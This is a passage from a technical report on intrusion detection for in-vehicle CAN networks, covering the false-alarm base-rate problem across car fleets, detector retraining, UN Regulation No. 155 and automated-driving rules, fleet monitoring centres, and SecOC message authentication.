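| Model | Known car, known attacks | Unknown car, known attacks | Known car, unknown attacks | Unknown car, unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
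| Extra trees | 0.444 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.314 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.088 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

None of the four detectors performed well, even on the Impala, the car they were trained on. They detected almost no attacks on the Silverado, although Chevrolet makes both vehicles. They did about as badly with new attacks on the Impala, so these results do not show that an unknown car is harder for them than an unknown attack.

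### Retraining for each model and after each update

The transfer results suggest that a carmaker needs at least a new baseline of normal traffic for every model, and perhaps for every trim. The amount needed depends on the detector. If the 10% that Khreasat and Villarrubia González used refers to all of ROAD's normal recordings, that is about 18 minutes. Rajapaksha used about 17 hours, with four for the first training, one to check progress, two to set thresholds and the remaining ten or so for retraining.

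Rare messages account for much of that. A message sent 100 times a second gives a neural network 360,000 examples in an hour, while one sent once a second gives it 3,600. In the CAN-MIRGU car, a rare message carries the driving mode, and retraining raised the identifier detector's detection rate on an attack that forged this mode from 70% to 84%.

A software update can make an existing baseline obsolete. Suppose a brake unit reports every 20 milliseconds, so that the timing rule's threshold is 70 milliseconds, and an update doubles the reporting rate. Six normal messages now span 50 milliseconds, which is below the threshold, and every updated car raises a constant alarm. Because the carmaker writes the update, it can send a new baseline with it. For a neural network, that means driving test cars with the new software long enough to retrain the network before release. None of these experiments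 included an update, and nobody has reported how much a typical one disturbs a trained detector.

Cars could also do some of the learning themselves. In *CANMentor*, a November 2026 proposal, a small model in each car makes the immediate decisions and trains from time to time on the predictions of a large language model in the cloud. This keeps the heavy computing out of the car, but the car needs a connection, and the carmaker has to trust the large model's predictions on unlabelled traffic.

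Rajapaksha's identifier detector can retrain on the Raspberry Pi without a cloud, but detection has to pause during retraining because the computer cannot do both fast enough. Retraining on the road also means an intruder could corrupt the training data so that the detector classifies forged traffic as normal. Rajapaksha added a filter that discards suspicious stretches of traffic before training. It caught every tampered sample in tests, but the tests covered only simple tampering.

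With normal traffic from a new car model, a carmaker can measure only a detector's false alarm rate, no matter how much traffic it collects. Measuring the detection rate requires attacking that model. For the CAN-MIRGU car, the tests required a proving ground, trained drivers and a partner company, and the team still had to simulate the suspension and masquerade attacks.

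## False alarms across a fleet

A carmaker can at least measure a detector's false alarm rate by recording normal traffic from a new model. That rate has to be far lower than most published ones, because the detector in each car has millions of chances to make a mistake every hour and real attacks are extremely rare.

*can-fp* (2024), a paper for the PST conference on privacy, security and trust, estimates that a false positive rate of 0.00001, or one normal message in 100,000, means about ten false positives every ten minutes, because a car can send millions of messages in that time. The Technical University of Denmark's *Brooke Elizabeth Lampe* page lists the paper among Lampe's publications. Lampe's doctoral thesis, *Data-Centric Automotive Cybersecurity*, completed under the name Kidmose (2025), presents it as one of several new methods. Lampe and Meng (2023), in *can-logic*, had already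 named false positives as the practical obstacle to using detectors in cars.

### From ten minutes to a year

The calculation assumes that a car sends a million messages every ten minutes, or six million an hour, and drives for 300 hours a year, or about 50 minutes a day. The message rate is slightly low for the cars described so far. For example, the ROAD recordings that Blevins and colleagues used for testing hold roughly 1.3 million messages for every ten minutes.

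False alarms per hour = 6,000,000 × 0.00001 = 60

For one false alarm per car per year, the rate would have to be 1 / (6,000,000 × 300), or about 0.00000000056.

| False positive rate per message | False alarms per hour | Per car per year | Across a million cars, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 600 | 180,000 | 490 million |
| 0.00001 | 60 | 18,000 | 49 million |
| 0.00000000056 | 0.0033 | 1 | 2,700 |

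The detectors in recent papers are far from the bottom row. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) trained four tree-based models and a neural network on ROAD. The models wrongly flagged between 384 and 966 of 450,554 normal messages, or 0.09% to 0.21%. Even these small percentages amount to between 5,100 and 12,900 false alarms an hour.

Lampe and Meng warn that drivers used to false alarms may ignore a real one, and that drivers may switch the detector off if the alarms irritate them enough. A driver might tolerate one false alarm a year, but at that rate a carmaker would receive about 2,700 false alerts a day from a million cars. If the cars responded by stopping, some would stop in traffic for no reason.

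A carmaker would need about 900 hours of driving without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that a detector meets this target. If the true rate were one false alarm in 300 hours, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 900 hours (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The CAN-MIRGU dataset has about 17 hours of normal traffic. A detector that raised no false alarms in those 17 hours could still raise one every six hours, or about 50 a year per car. A carmaker with a large enough test fleet could collect 900 hours in a day or two, but university researchers with one car could not.

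### Why almost every alarm would be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains the underlying problem for office computers, using a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess much higher because they ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

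Bayes' formula gives the same answer for a detector. If D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × D / (P(attack) × D + P(normal) × F)

Axelsson applied this to a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. With F at 0.00001, a detector raises about ten false alarms a day. If it also flags all 20 intrusion records, two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it flags only 70% of those records, 58% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson thought that even a security officer with time to investigate every alarm would soon learn to ignore them if too many were false.

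A car has a much lower base rate. Suppose a real attack happens once in a million driving hours and injects 1,000 messages. The cars send six trillion messages in that time, so P(attack) is about 0.00000000017. With the same F of 0.00001 and perfect detection,

P(attack | alarm) = 0.00000000017 / (0.00000000017 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.000017

Only about one flagged message in 60,000 would come from the attack, compared with two in three at the computer installation using the same detector. About 60 million false alarms would precede the attack. Improving the detection rate can't help, because the example already assumes perfect detection.

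Even if each car had only one false alarm per year, there would still be about 3,333 false alarms for every attack, assuming one attack per million driving hours and 300 hours of driving per car per year. A carmaker might accept that ratio if an alarm only writes a log entry, but it is too high to justify taking steering control away from the driver or automated system.

A rate of one attack per million hours is also probably far too high for cars today. The 1.4 million vehicles in the Jeep recall would drive about 420 million hours a year, so they would face about 420 attacks in that time. NHTSA investigated the owners' reports and confirmed no attacks.

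The base rate of attacks could rise suddenly if someone remotely exploited the same vulnerability in many cars at once. A fleet of a million cars that each raise one false alarm a year produces about 114 alarms an hour. If 10,000 cars raised an alarm within the same hour, the carmaker could be almost certain that something was wrong, even though no single alarm would be convincing. That would help it protect the rest of the fleet, but the first cars attacked would already have received the forged commands.

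### Alarms that arrive together

The figure of 60 false alarms an hour counts every flagged message as a separate alarm. This is too pessimistic if the false positives come in bursts, as they often will. Lampe and Meng give the example of accessory mode, in which some electronics are on but the car isn't being driven. The bus then carries fewer identifiers and far fewer messages, so a detector that learned only from driving would probably produce a burst of false positives.

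If the software merged those flags, the driver would get one alarm. Suppose the 60 false positives an hour arrive as one burst of 600 every ten hours. The driver then gets 30 alarms a year instead of 18,000. That is still 30 times the target, and merging does nothing about the event that caused the burst.

*can-fp* identifies another kind of burst, which occurs during real attacks. When forged and genuine messages alternate, the pattern looks abnormal and the models flag the genuine messages too. The timing rule in the ROAD benchmark also flagged the genuine message that followed two forged ones. Arguably the detector has done its job in these cases, because it raised the alarm during an attack. The abstract reports that excluding them can significantly improve the false positive rate for a number of machine learning models, but it doesn't name the models or give figures.

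This correction is reasonable for the fleet calculation, because nearly all driving takes place without an attack. False positives during an attack do not wake anyone up unnecessarily. But the normal messages sent during the attack have to come out of the calculation too. Suppose a recording has a million normal messages, half of them sent during an attack, and a model flags 900 of those and 100 of the rest:

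| Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Everything included | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Attack-related false positives removed, all normal messages kept | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| The whole attack period removed | 100 / 500,000 = 0.02% |

Only the last figure estimates what would happen on an ordinary drive.

The paper justifies the exclusion by arguing that many responses to an attack require only knowing that one is happening. That is true of warning the driver or slowing down, but not of isolating a control unit, where flagging the wrong messages could lead the car to switch off the wrong unit.

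*can-fp* also tests how each message's arrival time and the gap since the previous message affect false positives. The gap is a natural clue to injection, but arrival time is a riskier input because a model could learn when the attacks took place in a recording, which is useless for any other drive. Erbacher (2022) asked for this sort of work in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, arguing that researchers usually report which attacks they detect but give the number of false positives without examining what causes them.

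### Waiting for more evidence

A detector can wait for several anomalous messages before raising an alarm. *Review of the Security of Backward-Compatible Automotive Inter-ECU Communication* (2019) describes one that waits for three in a row. Blevins and colleagues used similar rules in their ROAD detectors, reasoning that an intruder who injects messages must keep doing so because the genuine sender keeps restoring the true value.

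The benefit of requiring several flags in a row depends on whether the detector's mistakes are independent. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal messages. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If they cluster, so that a message following a false flag has a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged too, the chance is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000.

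| Flags needed in a row | False alarms per hour, independent mistakes | False alarms per hour, clustered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1,500 |

The rule brings a mediocre detector close to one false alarm per car per year if its mistakes are independent, but only cuts the number to a quarter if they are clustered. Real traffic is somewhere in between, and I don't think anyone should assume the mistakes are close to independent. The situations that cause false flags, such as a wheel spinning on ice or a change of mode, affect many consecutive messages.

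The price of waiting is delay. If forged messages arrive 100 times a second and the detector flags every one, the third comes 20 milliseconds after the first, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 centimetres. For a message sent ten times a second, it travels six metres. The delay grows quickly when the detector catches only some forged messages. If it flags each with probability d, independently of the others, the average number of forged messages before three flags in a row is

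N = (1 − d³) / (d³ × (1 − d))

| Share of forged messages flagged | Average messages until the alarm | Delay at 100 a second | Delay at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 0.03 s | 0.3 s |
| 50% | 14 | 0.13 s | 1.3 s |
| 30% | 51 | 0.5 s | 5 s |

In the openpilot simulations, a wrong steering command led to a hazard in about 1.4 seconds. A good detector can therefore apply this rule to steering commands in time, but a weak one may not, especially if the message is infrequent.

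### Rates with the same name

Two detectors that each report a false positive rate of 0.1% can differ greatly in how often they bother a driver, depending on what each one classifies.

| What the detector judges | Judgements per hour | False alarms per hour at 0.1% | Rate needed for one false alarm in 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message | 6,000,000 | 6,000 | 0.00000000056 |
| Each 25-millisecond window | 144,000 | 144 | 0.000000023 |
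| Each one-second window | 3,600 | 3.6 | 0.00000093 |

The neural network in Hossain and Moriano's ordinary test has a false positive rate of 0.085% per message. The content detector in the CAN-MIRGU car had a rate of about 0.1% per 25-millisecond window on several attacks. The first rate is lower, but it implies about 35 times as many false alarms an hour because it applies to every message rather than every window.

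No fixed formula converts one rate into the other. If a window holds 50 messages and each has an independent probability f of a false flag, the chance of at least one in the window is

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

For f = 0.085%, this is about 4.2%. If the false flags instead come in blocks that fill whole windows, only 0.085% of windows are affected. The same per-message rate can therefore give per-window rates that differ by a factor of about 50, and only someone with the original traffic can tell which is right.

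Alarms per hour of normal driving would be easier to compare, as long as researchers also said how they merged repeated alarms. *SAIDuCANT* (Olufowobi, Young and colleagues, 2019) came close to this with measures designed for cars, one of which counts the false positives before the detector catches a real attack. Its detector calculates the earliest and latest times each message should finish, allowing for possible waits behind other messages on the bus, and flags messages outside those limits. In four attack scenarios, it raised at most one false positive before detecting the attack, while other timing detectors averaged more than a hundred.

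That is much more useful than a difference in F1, but the count depends on how much normal traffic comes before the attack. One false positive in ten minutes would still amount to 1,800 a year.

Erbacher found conflicting definitions of "false alarm rate" in research on computer networks. The table applies four of them to the hypothetical detector from the start of this report, which caught 90 of 100 injected messages and wrongly flagged 99 of 9,900 normal ones.

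| Definition of "false alarm rate" | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of normal messages flagged | 1% |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | 52% |
| Share of attack messages missed | 10% |
| Average of the first and third | 5.5% |

The last two make little sense, since a missed attack doesn't raise an alarm. Erbacher also found a survey comparing rates from papers that used different formulas. Car research has a similar problem. *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks* (Ghadi and Mohd, 2026) reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that evaluation methods often vary significantly.

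### Messages chosen to mislead a detector

A carmaker can reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, but the detector will then miss more forged messages. In Hossain and Moriano's ordinary test, the neural network raised less than half as many false alarms as the tree-based models. It also missed 25% of the forged messages, while the tree-based models missed about 11%.

Hossain and Moriano then made small changes to the messages' contents to see whether this could mislead the models. The table shows the share of forged messages each model missed in the attack that falsely turns on the reversing lights, before the changes and in the most damaging test.

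| Model | Missed, original messages | Missed, altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 1.8% | 95% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 93% |
| Extra trees | 1.8% | 50% |
| XGBoost | 2.1% | 93% |
| Neural network | 11% | 46% |

Results differed for other attacks. For example, extra trees still caught every altered message in the fuzzing attack. The coolant attack results mean little because they are based on only six altered messages.

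The simulated intruder had the big advantage of knowing one detector fully. Hossain and Moriano designed the message changes against the neural network and reused them on the tree-based models, so knowledge of one model was enough to mislead others with the same input and training data. A real intruder may have neither the model nor the data. Hossain and Moriano also do not claim that the altered messages would still have the intended effect on a car, so some of those that got past the models may have been harmless.

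Hossain and Moriano also tried to provoke false alarms by altering normal messages. The models wrongly flagged less than 2% of these messages in every test, and the researchers consider the models robust to such changes. By the arithmetic above, flagging 1% of normal traffic would produce 60,000 false alarms an hour. An intruder would be unlikely to alter all of a car's traffic, but far fewer alarms would be enough to make a driver switch the detector off.

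All five models classify each message separately, using its eight data bytes and ignoring its arrival time. The ROAD attacks in this test add messages to the bus, so a simple frequency rule could still catch them whatever their contents. Using this rule alongside a model would make such attacks harder, but it would add a second source of false alarms. The rule would add no protection against a masquerade attack.

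## UN Regulation No. 155 and detectors in production cars

In the European Union, before a carmaker can sell a new car model, it must show a government authority how it deals with attacks on that model, including how it detects them. This requirement comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Countries apply the regulation through their own law. The consolidated text includes amendments up to January 2025 and covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, which means almost every new road vehicle.

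### How approval works

A manufacturer needs a certificate for its organisation and an approval for each vehicle type, meaning a group of vehicles with essentially the same electronics and outside connections. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers the company's processes for identifying risks, testing its vehicles, watching for attacks and responding to them.

For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from the threats listed in Annex 5, protect the vehicle in proportion to those risks, and test the protections. The approval authority, or a test body acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, mainly those against risks that the assessment rated high.

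After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on what its monitoring found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the authority finds the reports insufficient, it may withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, and the manufacturer can then lose its vehicle approvals too.

The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) limits the on-site audit of a company's processes to five days. For a vehicle type, it allows at most three days for the on-site assessment and two for repeating the manufacturer's tests. Officials score each checklist item 2, 1 or 0. The vehicle passes if the average is at least 1.7, no item scores 0 and the repeated tests succeed.

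If the checklist had seven items, including detection, a vehicle that scored 1 on detection and one other item and 2 on the rest would average 1.71 and pass with a mediocre detector. Two days of tests can show that a detector reacts to a staged attack, but they can't establish its false alarm rate, because confirming a rate of one false alarm per car per year takes about 900 hours of driving.

Only a vehicle manufacturer can get approval under the regulation, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A company that sells detectors therefore can't get its product approved. The manufacturer has to show that it has managed the risks from its suppliers and that the finished vehicle complies.

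### Whether a car must have a detector

The main duty is in paragraph 7.3.7, which requires the manufacturer to take measures for each vehicle type to "detect and prevent" attacks, support its own monitoring, and provide data for investigating attacks. A car like the 2014 Jeep, which kept almost no trace of the attack on it, would have trouble meeting the data requirement. The manufacturer's monitoring must be continual, include cars already on the road, and be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs.

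None of these provisions mentions an intrusion detection system or specifies where detection should happen in the car. Annex 5 is more specific. It pairs each threat with a protective measure, though some measures are worded more strongly than others.

| Threat | Measure in Annex 5 | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | "shall" |
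| Flooding, including of a CAN bus | Detect the attack and recover from it | "shall" |
| Unauthorized access to vehicle systems | Prevent and detect it | "shall" |
| Malicious messages on the internal network, such as CAN | Detect malicious messages or activity | "should be considered" |

A forged steering command on the CAN bus falls in the last row, which has the weakest wording. The manufacturer must consider detecting it, but can rely on other protections, such as a gateway and message authentication, if it convinces the authority that they are sufficient. But a manufacturer that identifies flooding as a relevant risk must have some means of detecting it, though a simple check of bus load might be enough. Annex 5 also suggests that comparing data from different sources could reveal falsified driving data, which is the idea behind detectors such as CANShield.

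UN Regulation No. 155 requires an ability to detect attacks, but not a detector of injected CAN messages in every car. It also sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. Each national authority decides what performance it will accept for each requirement and uploads its criteria to a secure UN database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. If they still disagree, a UN working party has to settle on a common interpretation.

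There is a reasonable case for not setting a numerical threshold. A rule that demanded 99% detection without specifying the attacks and how to count them would be easy to meet by testing on a recording as undemanding as Car-Hacking. But without a threshold, two carmakers can hold the same approval even if one's detector raises a thousand times as many false alarms as the other's. A regulator could reduce this problem without choosing a threshold by requiring companies to report false alarms per hour of normal driving and results on a common set of staged attacks.

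### Dates, countries and the engineering standard

The original text dates from 22 January 2021, according to *UN Regulation No. 155* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The EU applied the regulation to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2024. Great Britain followed for new types on 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car security supplier VicOne. The British rules exclude trailers.

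The regulation doesn't apply retroactively to cars already owned, and it made allowances for designs already under way. For types approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have followed the full process during development only had to show that it had adequately considered cyber security. If a listed protection was technically infeasible, the manufacturer could use another. Motorcycles have the same allowance until July 2029.

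Most manufacturers organise the work around ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. It describes how to manage cyber security risk in a vehicle's electronics from concept to the end of the vehicle's life. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, estimate how feasible each attack is and how bad the result would be, and decide how to respond. They keep watching for new weaknesses after the vehicle goes on sale. The standard prescribes a process but leaves the choice of technology to the engineers, so a company can follow it and still conclude that a particular car doesn't need a CAN detector.

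Regulation No. 155 mentions the standard only as an example of what an authority's staff should know, but the two are more closely linked in practice. The UN's interpretation document refers to the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that makes these rules, updated that document in 2022 to match the published version of the standard. Italy requires its cyber security assessors to take at least 40 hours of training on the regulation and the standard.

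### China and the United States

China has a mandatory standard for vehicle cyber security, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it requires a management system, but it adds technical requirements and test methods for the vehicle. China seems to be taking the same approach to automated driving. A Chinese delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that China's rule would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

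The United States doesn't apply Regulation No. 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no government body approves a model's cyber security before it goes on sale. NHTSA publishes voluntary cyber security best practices, but once a model is on sale, the agency can treat a security weakness as a safety defect and press for a recall, as it did with the Jeep.

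A company selling the same car in Germany and Texas must document its detection measures for the German sale before the first car leaves the factory, but it may never have to explain them for the Texan sale unless something goes wrong. American buyers probably still benefit from these measures because building two versions of the electronics costs money, though the company could choose to do so.

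### The new rules for automated driving

The argument for detection before automation applies most directly to self-driving cars, for which the World Forum adopted rules in June 2026. The rules come in two forms with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law.

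Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice. The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

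The new rules cover level 3 and above. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, mainly through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Systems must also include cyber security and software update capabilities, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, another security supplier, describes cyber security under the rules as a duty for the vehicle's whole life, consistent with Regulation No. 155.

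Neither summary lists an in-car detector, a detection rate or a maximum reaction time among the requirements. This fits the rules' general design, which relies more on management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A manufacturer could include forged commands in its safety case, and an assessor could ask about them, but a level 3 car doesn't have to pass a set test in which someone injects a steering command at motorway speed.

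One proposal for the accompanying guidance would change which incidents a manufacturer reports, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. It replaces the item "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any cyber security threat to such a unit, and deletes "ADS control channel manipulated". The new wording is broader because a manufacturer would have to report a threat before anyone had taken over a unit. But the deleted item was the only one that directly described a forged driving command, which a reporting engineer might not think of as a threat to a particular unit.

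Discussion papers from October 2026 also cover stopping a car safely, which the rules call reaching a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper lists reasons a car might do this, such as a collision, a fault, a driver who doesn't take over, or remote termination, in which someone outside the car disables its automated driving until further notice. Remote termination could protect a fleet after the first few cars come under attack. An intruder would also want to send this command, so it needs strong protection. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA informal group status report to GRVA* shows that the UN's cyber security group is separately discussing remote operation as part of possible changes to Regulation No. 155.

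In the United States, no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft before the vote. It is also collecting comments on new voluntary guidance from July 2026 until July 2027. The possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, but none is titled "cyber security".

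### From a sensor in the car to an analyst

Carmakers that install detectors usually connect them to a monitoring centre. The chain starts with sensors, here meaning software that detects suspicious activity. A sensor in the gateway monitors traffic from several networks, so it can detect a steering command coming from the entertainment side, which should not send one. Sensors in individual control units can detect failed logins, rejected software updates or messages with a wrong authentication tag.

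Carmakers know what every message in their cars means, which gives them an advantage over the university researchers who built most of the published detectors. They can write rules from the specification, as Lazeski and colleagues recommend, without learning everything from recordings. PlaxidityX, which supplies such detectors, says in *IDS False Positives* that carmakers can use its software to generate an optimised set of rules in as little as two weeks. If so, needing a new baseline for every model is less of an obstacle in production than it looked in the research.

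Control units come from many suppliers, so they need a common way to report what their sensors detect. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises control unit software, has had a specification for this since 2020. Sensors pass security events to a software module called the intrusion detection system manager, which filters them. Events that pass the filter become "qualified" security events. The manager can store these in the control unit and send them to a reporter, a central component that forwards them to the manufacturer. The specification leaves the carmaker to decide how a sensor recognises a forged message.

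The manager's filters reduce the false alarms calculated in the previous section. The manager can pass on only every tenth event, for example, combine all events within a set time into one report with a count, or drop events unless enough of them arrive together. Suppose a sensor flags 60 normal messages an hour at random times. If the manager requires five flags within a second, almost none of these false flags get through. If it also combines each second's flags into one report, an attack that injects 100 messages a second for three seconds produces three reports instead of 300.

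But false flags that come in bursts still pass this filter, and an intruder who sends one forged message a second goes unreported because the sensor never raises five flags in a second. The filter reduces traffic to the monitoring centre but also blocks reports of some attacks, and a published figure for a detector isn't enough to work out how many without the filter settings.

At the centre, software groups the alerts and analysts examine what remains. Grouping is unavoidable because there are too many alerts to examine one by one. If a fleet has 500,000 cars and each car's detector raises only one false alert a year, 20 analysts who each work 220 days a year would each receive about 114 alerts a day, which leaves around four minutes per alert. According to PlaxidityX, confirming that an alert is genuine can take weeks in some centres.

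Comparing cars can reveal or rule out an attack on the fleet. If 400 cars of one model raise the same alert the morning after a software update, the update is the likely cause.

### Alerts for later and action on the road

An alert to a monitoring centre and an action by the car are separate functions, though people often use "detection" for both.

| Step | Who or what acts | Time it takes | Effect on the attack under way |
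|---|---|---|---|
| Discard a forged message | Gateway or receiving control unit | Microseconds to milliseconds | Stops it, if the judgement is right |
| Choose a safe response | The car | About 30 milliseconds in the REACT prototype, plus the manoeuvre | May limit the harm |
| Confirm the alert | Analyst | Up to weeks, according to PlaxidityX | None |
| Correct the weakness | Carmaker | Often days or weeks | None, but protects against the next attack |

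In the openpilot simulations, an altered steering command took a second or two to cause a hazard, and only the first two rows can help that quickly. PlaxidityX says the car usually sends anomalies as alerts to the monitoring centre for analysis and response, as in the third row.

Logging alerts instead of acting on them automatically is sensible at current error rates, because a false alert in a log does far less harm than one that brakes the car. The carmaker can reserve automatic blocking for cases where the rule is nearly certain, such as when a message appears on a network where it never belongs.

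UN Regulation No. 155 allows manufacturers to rely on gateways and authentication to prevent attacks, and to meet much of their duty to detect them with logs and a monitoring centre. Manufacturers must mitigate threats "within a reasonable timeframe", a standard that applies to the company's response and not to the car's reaction. The regulation therefore falls well short of requiring that a car recognise forged commands before anyone trusts it to drive. A car can comply, with a working detector and a well-staffed monitoring centre, and still obey a forged command until analysts find out about it.

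### Evidence from the field

There appears to be no public, independent measurement of how well detectors perform in production cars. Such a measurement would need to include the number of cars, the hours driven, the number of alerts and the number of confirmed attacks. Most public information on their performance comes from companies that sell detectors.

According to PlaxidityX, an average of about 80% of the alerts from most first-generation car detectors are false positives. If that figure were right and all the other alerts were attacks, there would be one attack for every four false alerts. A fleet of 500,000 cars with one false alert per car per year would then have 125,000 attacks a year, and nobody has reported attacks on that scale. The other 20% probably include real anomalies that are not attacks, such as those caused by a faulty control unit or a mechanic's diagnostic tool.

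The company also estimates that false alerts would cost a carmaker with 500,000 cars $1.5 million to $2.3 million over 15 years, but the components add up to between $2.75 million and $6 million. Data costs of $2.50 to $4.50 per car come to $1.25 million to $2.25 million, and analysts' time, at $100,000 to $250,000 a year, adds $1.5 million to $3.75 million. Even $6 million is only 80 cents per car per year. On the supplier's own figures, then, false alerts cost little as long as they go to analysts and don't trigger the brakes.

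PlaxidityX reports zero false positives in production for its own product, citing internal data from customers and independent studies that it doesn't identify. This result means little without the hours driven and the detection rate, and the article includes neither.

Academic research doesn't fill the gap. Ghadi and Mohd found that researchers often call their detectors lightweight or real-time without enough practical testing to support the claim. In their comparison, they accept these labels only with evidence such as timing on car-grade hardware or experiments in a real vehicle. Even detectors that meet this standard have usually run in only one car, as in the CAN-MIRGU trial, rather than a fleet.

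Some of the missing data must exist, because manufacturers have to give the approval authority documents on the tests they used and the results, and report every year on their monitoring. But the regulation requires authorities to keep companies' protected know-how confidential, and it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the annual reports. Approval authorities may therefore have unpublished figures on how many alerts the cars raise and how many turn out to be attacks.

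Carmakers have understandable reasons not to publish such figures. Listing the attacks a detector catches would also reveal which ones it misses. A high alert count looks alarming in a headline even if nearly all the alerts are false, and a confirmed attack may lead to a recall or a lawsuit. Logs can reveal where people drive, and the regulation requires respect for drivers' privacy. Suppliers also don't want competitors to see how their products perform.

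These reasons apply much less to totals. An authority could publish the number of cars monitored, hours driven, alerts and confirmed attacks for all manufacturers together, without identifying a model or a detection rule. These figures would give the first public estimate of how common attacks are, which is needed to work out how many alarms are likely to be real. They would not give a detection rate, because they would omit attacks that no detector noticed. To measure that rate, someone independent would have to stage attacks on production cars and publish how many the cars detected.

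## CAN XL and preventing injection instead of detecting it

An alternative to detecting forged commands is to prevent them from working. Miller and Valasek leaned toward prevention when they advised makers of driverless cars to sign all communications inside the vehicle.

The usual way to prevent injection is to add a cryptographic tag to each message. AUTOSAR, the partnership that standardised how control units report security events, also standardised these tags as Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC).

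### A steering command with a tag

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) includes a profile for CAN. For a steering command, it works roughly like this:

1. The planning computer and the steering unit hold the same secret key, which is 128 bits long.
2. The planning computer takes the command, a number that identifies the kind of message, and a 64-bit counter. It runs all three through an encryption algorithm with the key, and the result is the tag.
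3. It sends the command along with 28 bits of the tag and the last 4 bits of the counter, then raises the counter by one.
4. The steering unit works out the full counter from those 4 bits and the last value it accepted, then computes the tag for itself.
5. If the two tags match, the steering unit acts on the command. If they don't, it can retry with the next possible counter value a set number of times before it discards the message.

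An intruder without the key can't compute the tag, and the counter stops the intruder from replaying a genuine message. Suppose the steering unit last accepted a message with counter value 1,000. The message carries only the counter's final four bits, which equal 8, and a replayed copy carries the same 8. The steering unit accepts only higher counter values, so it reads the 8 as 1,016, the next value with the same final four bits. The tag for 1,016 differs from the recorded one, so the steering unit rejects the copy.

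An intruder could in principle guess a tag, because the sender transmits only part of it. A random 28-bit tag has about a 1 in 268 million chance of being correct. At 100 forged messages a second, an intruder would need 31 days on average to get one accepted, and it would steer the car for a hundredth of a second. With the 24-bit tags in another AUTOSAR profile, the average is about 47 hours. The specification cites guidance that tags of 64 bits or more are long enough to protect against guessing, but a 64-bit tag would fill an entire CAN message.

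The check also very rarely rejects genuine messages, which fail only if something has gone wrong, such as a receiver losing track of the counter. In a car that steers itself, that fault matters because the steering unit would then reject genuine commands. The specification allows manufacturers to configure an override that lets through messages that failed the check, so the protection depends on how a carmaker sets it up.

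### Space, processing and keys

The tag and counter bits take up half of a CAN message's eight bytes. If a steering message already uses six bytes for signals, the carmaker has to move some of those signals elsewhere or use the standard's option of sending the tag in a second message. That option adds a lot of traffic. A full CAN message occupies roughly 120 bits on the wire, so 2,000 messages a second fill about half of a bus that runs at 500 kilobits per second. Doubling every message would fill nearly all of it, and low-priority messages would wait a long time for a gap.

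The calculations also take processing time. *CANsec*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPMS, explains that SecOC usually runs in software, where several layers of code place high demands on a control unit's main processor. A carmaker can save processing time by protecting only the most important messages, but must then identify them correctly.

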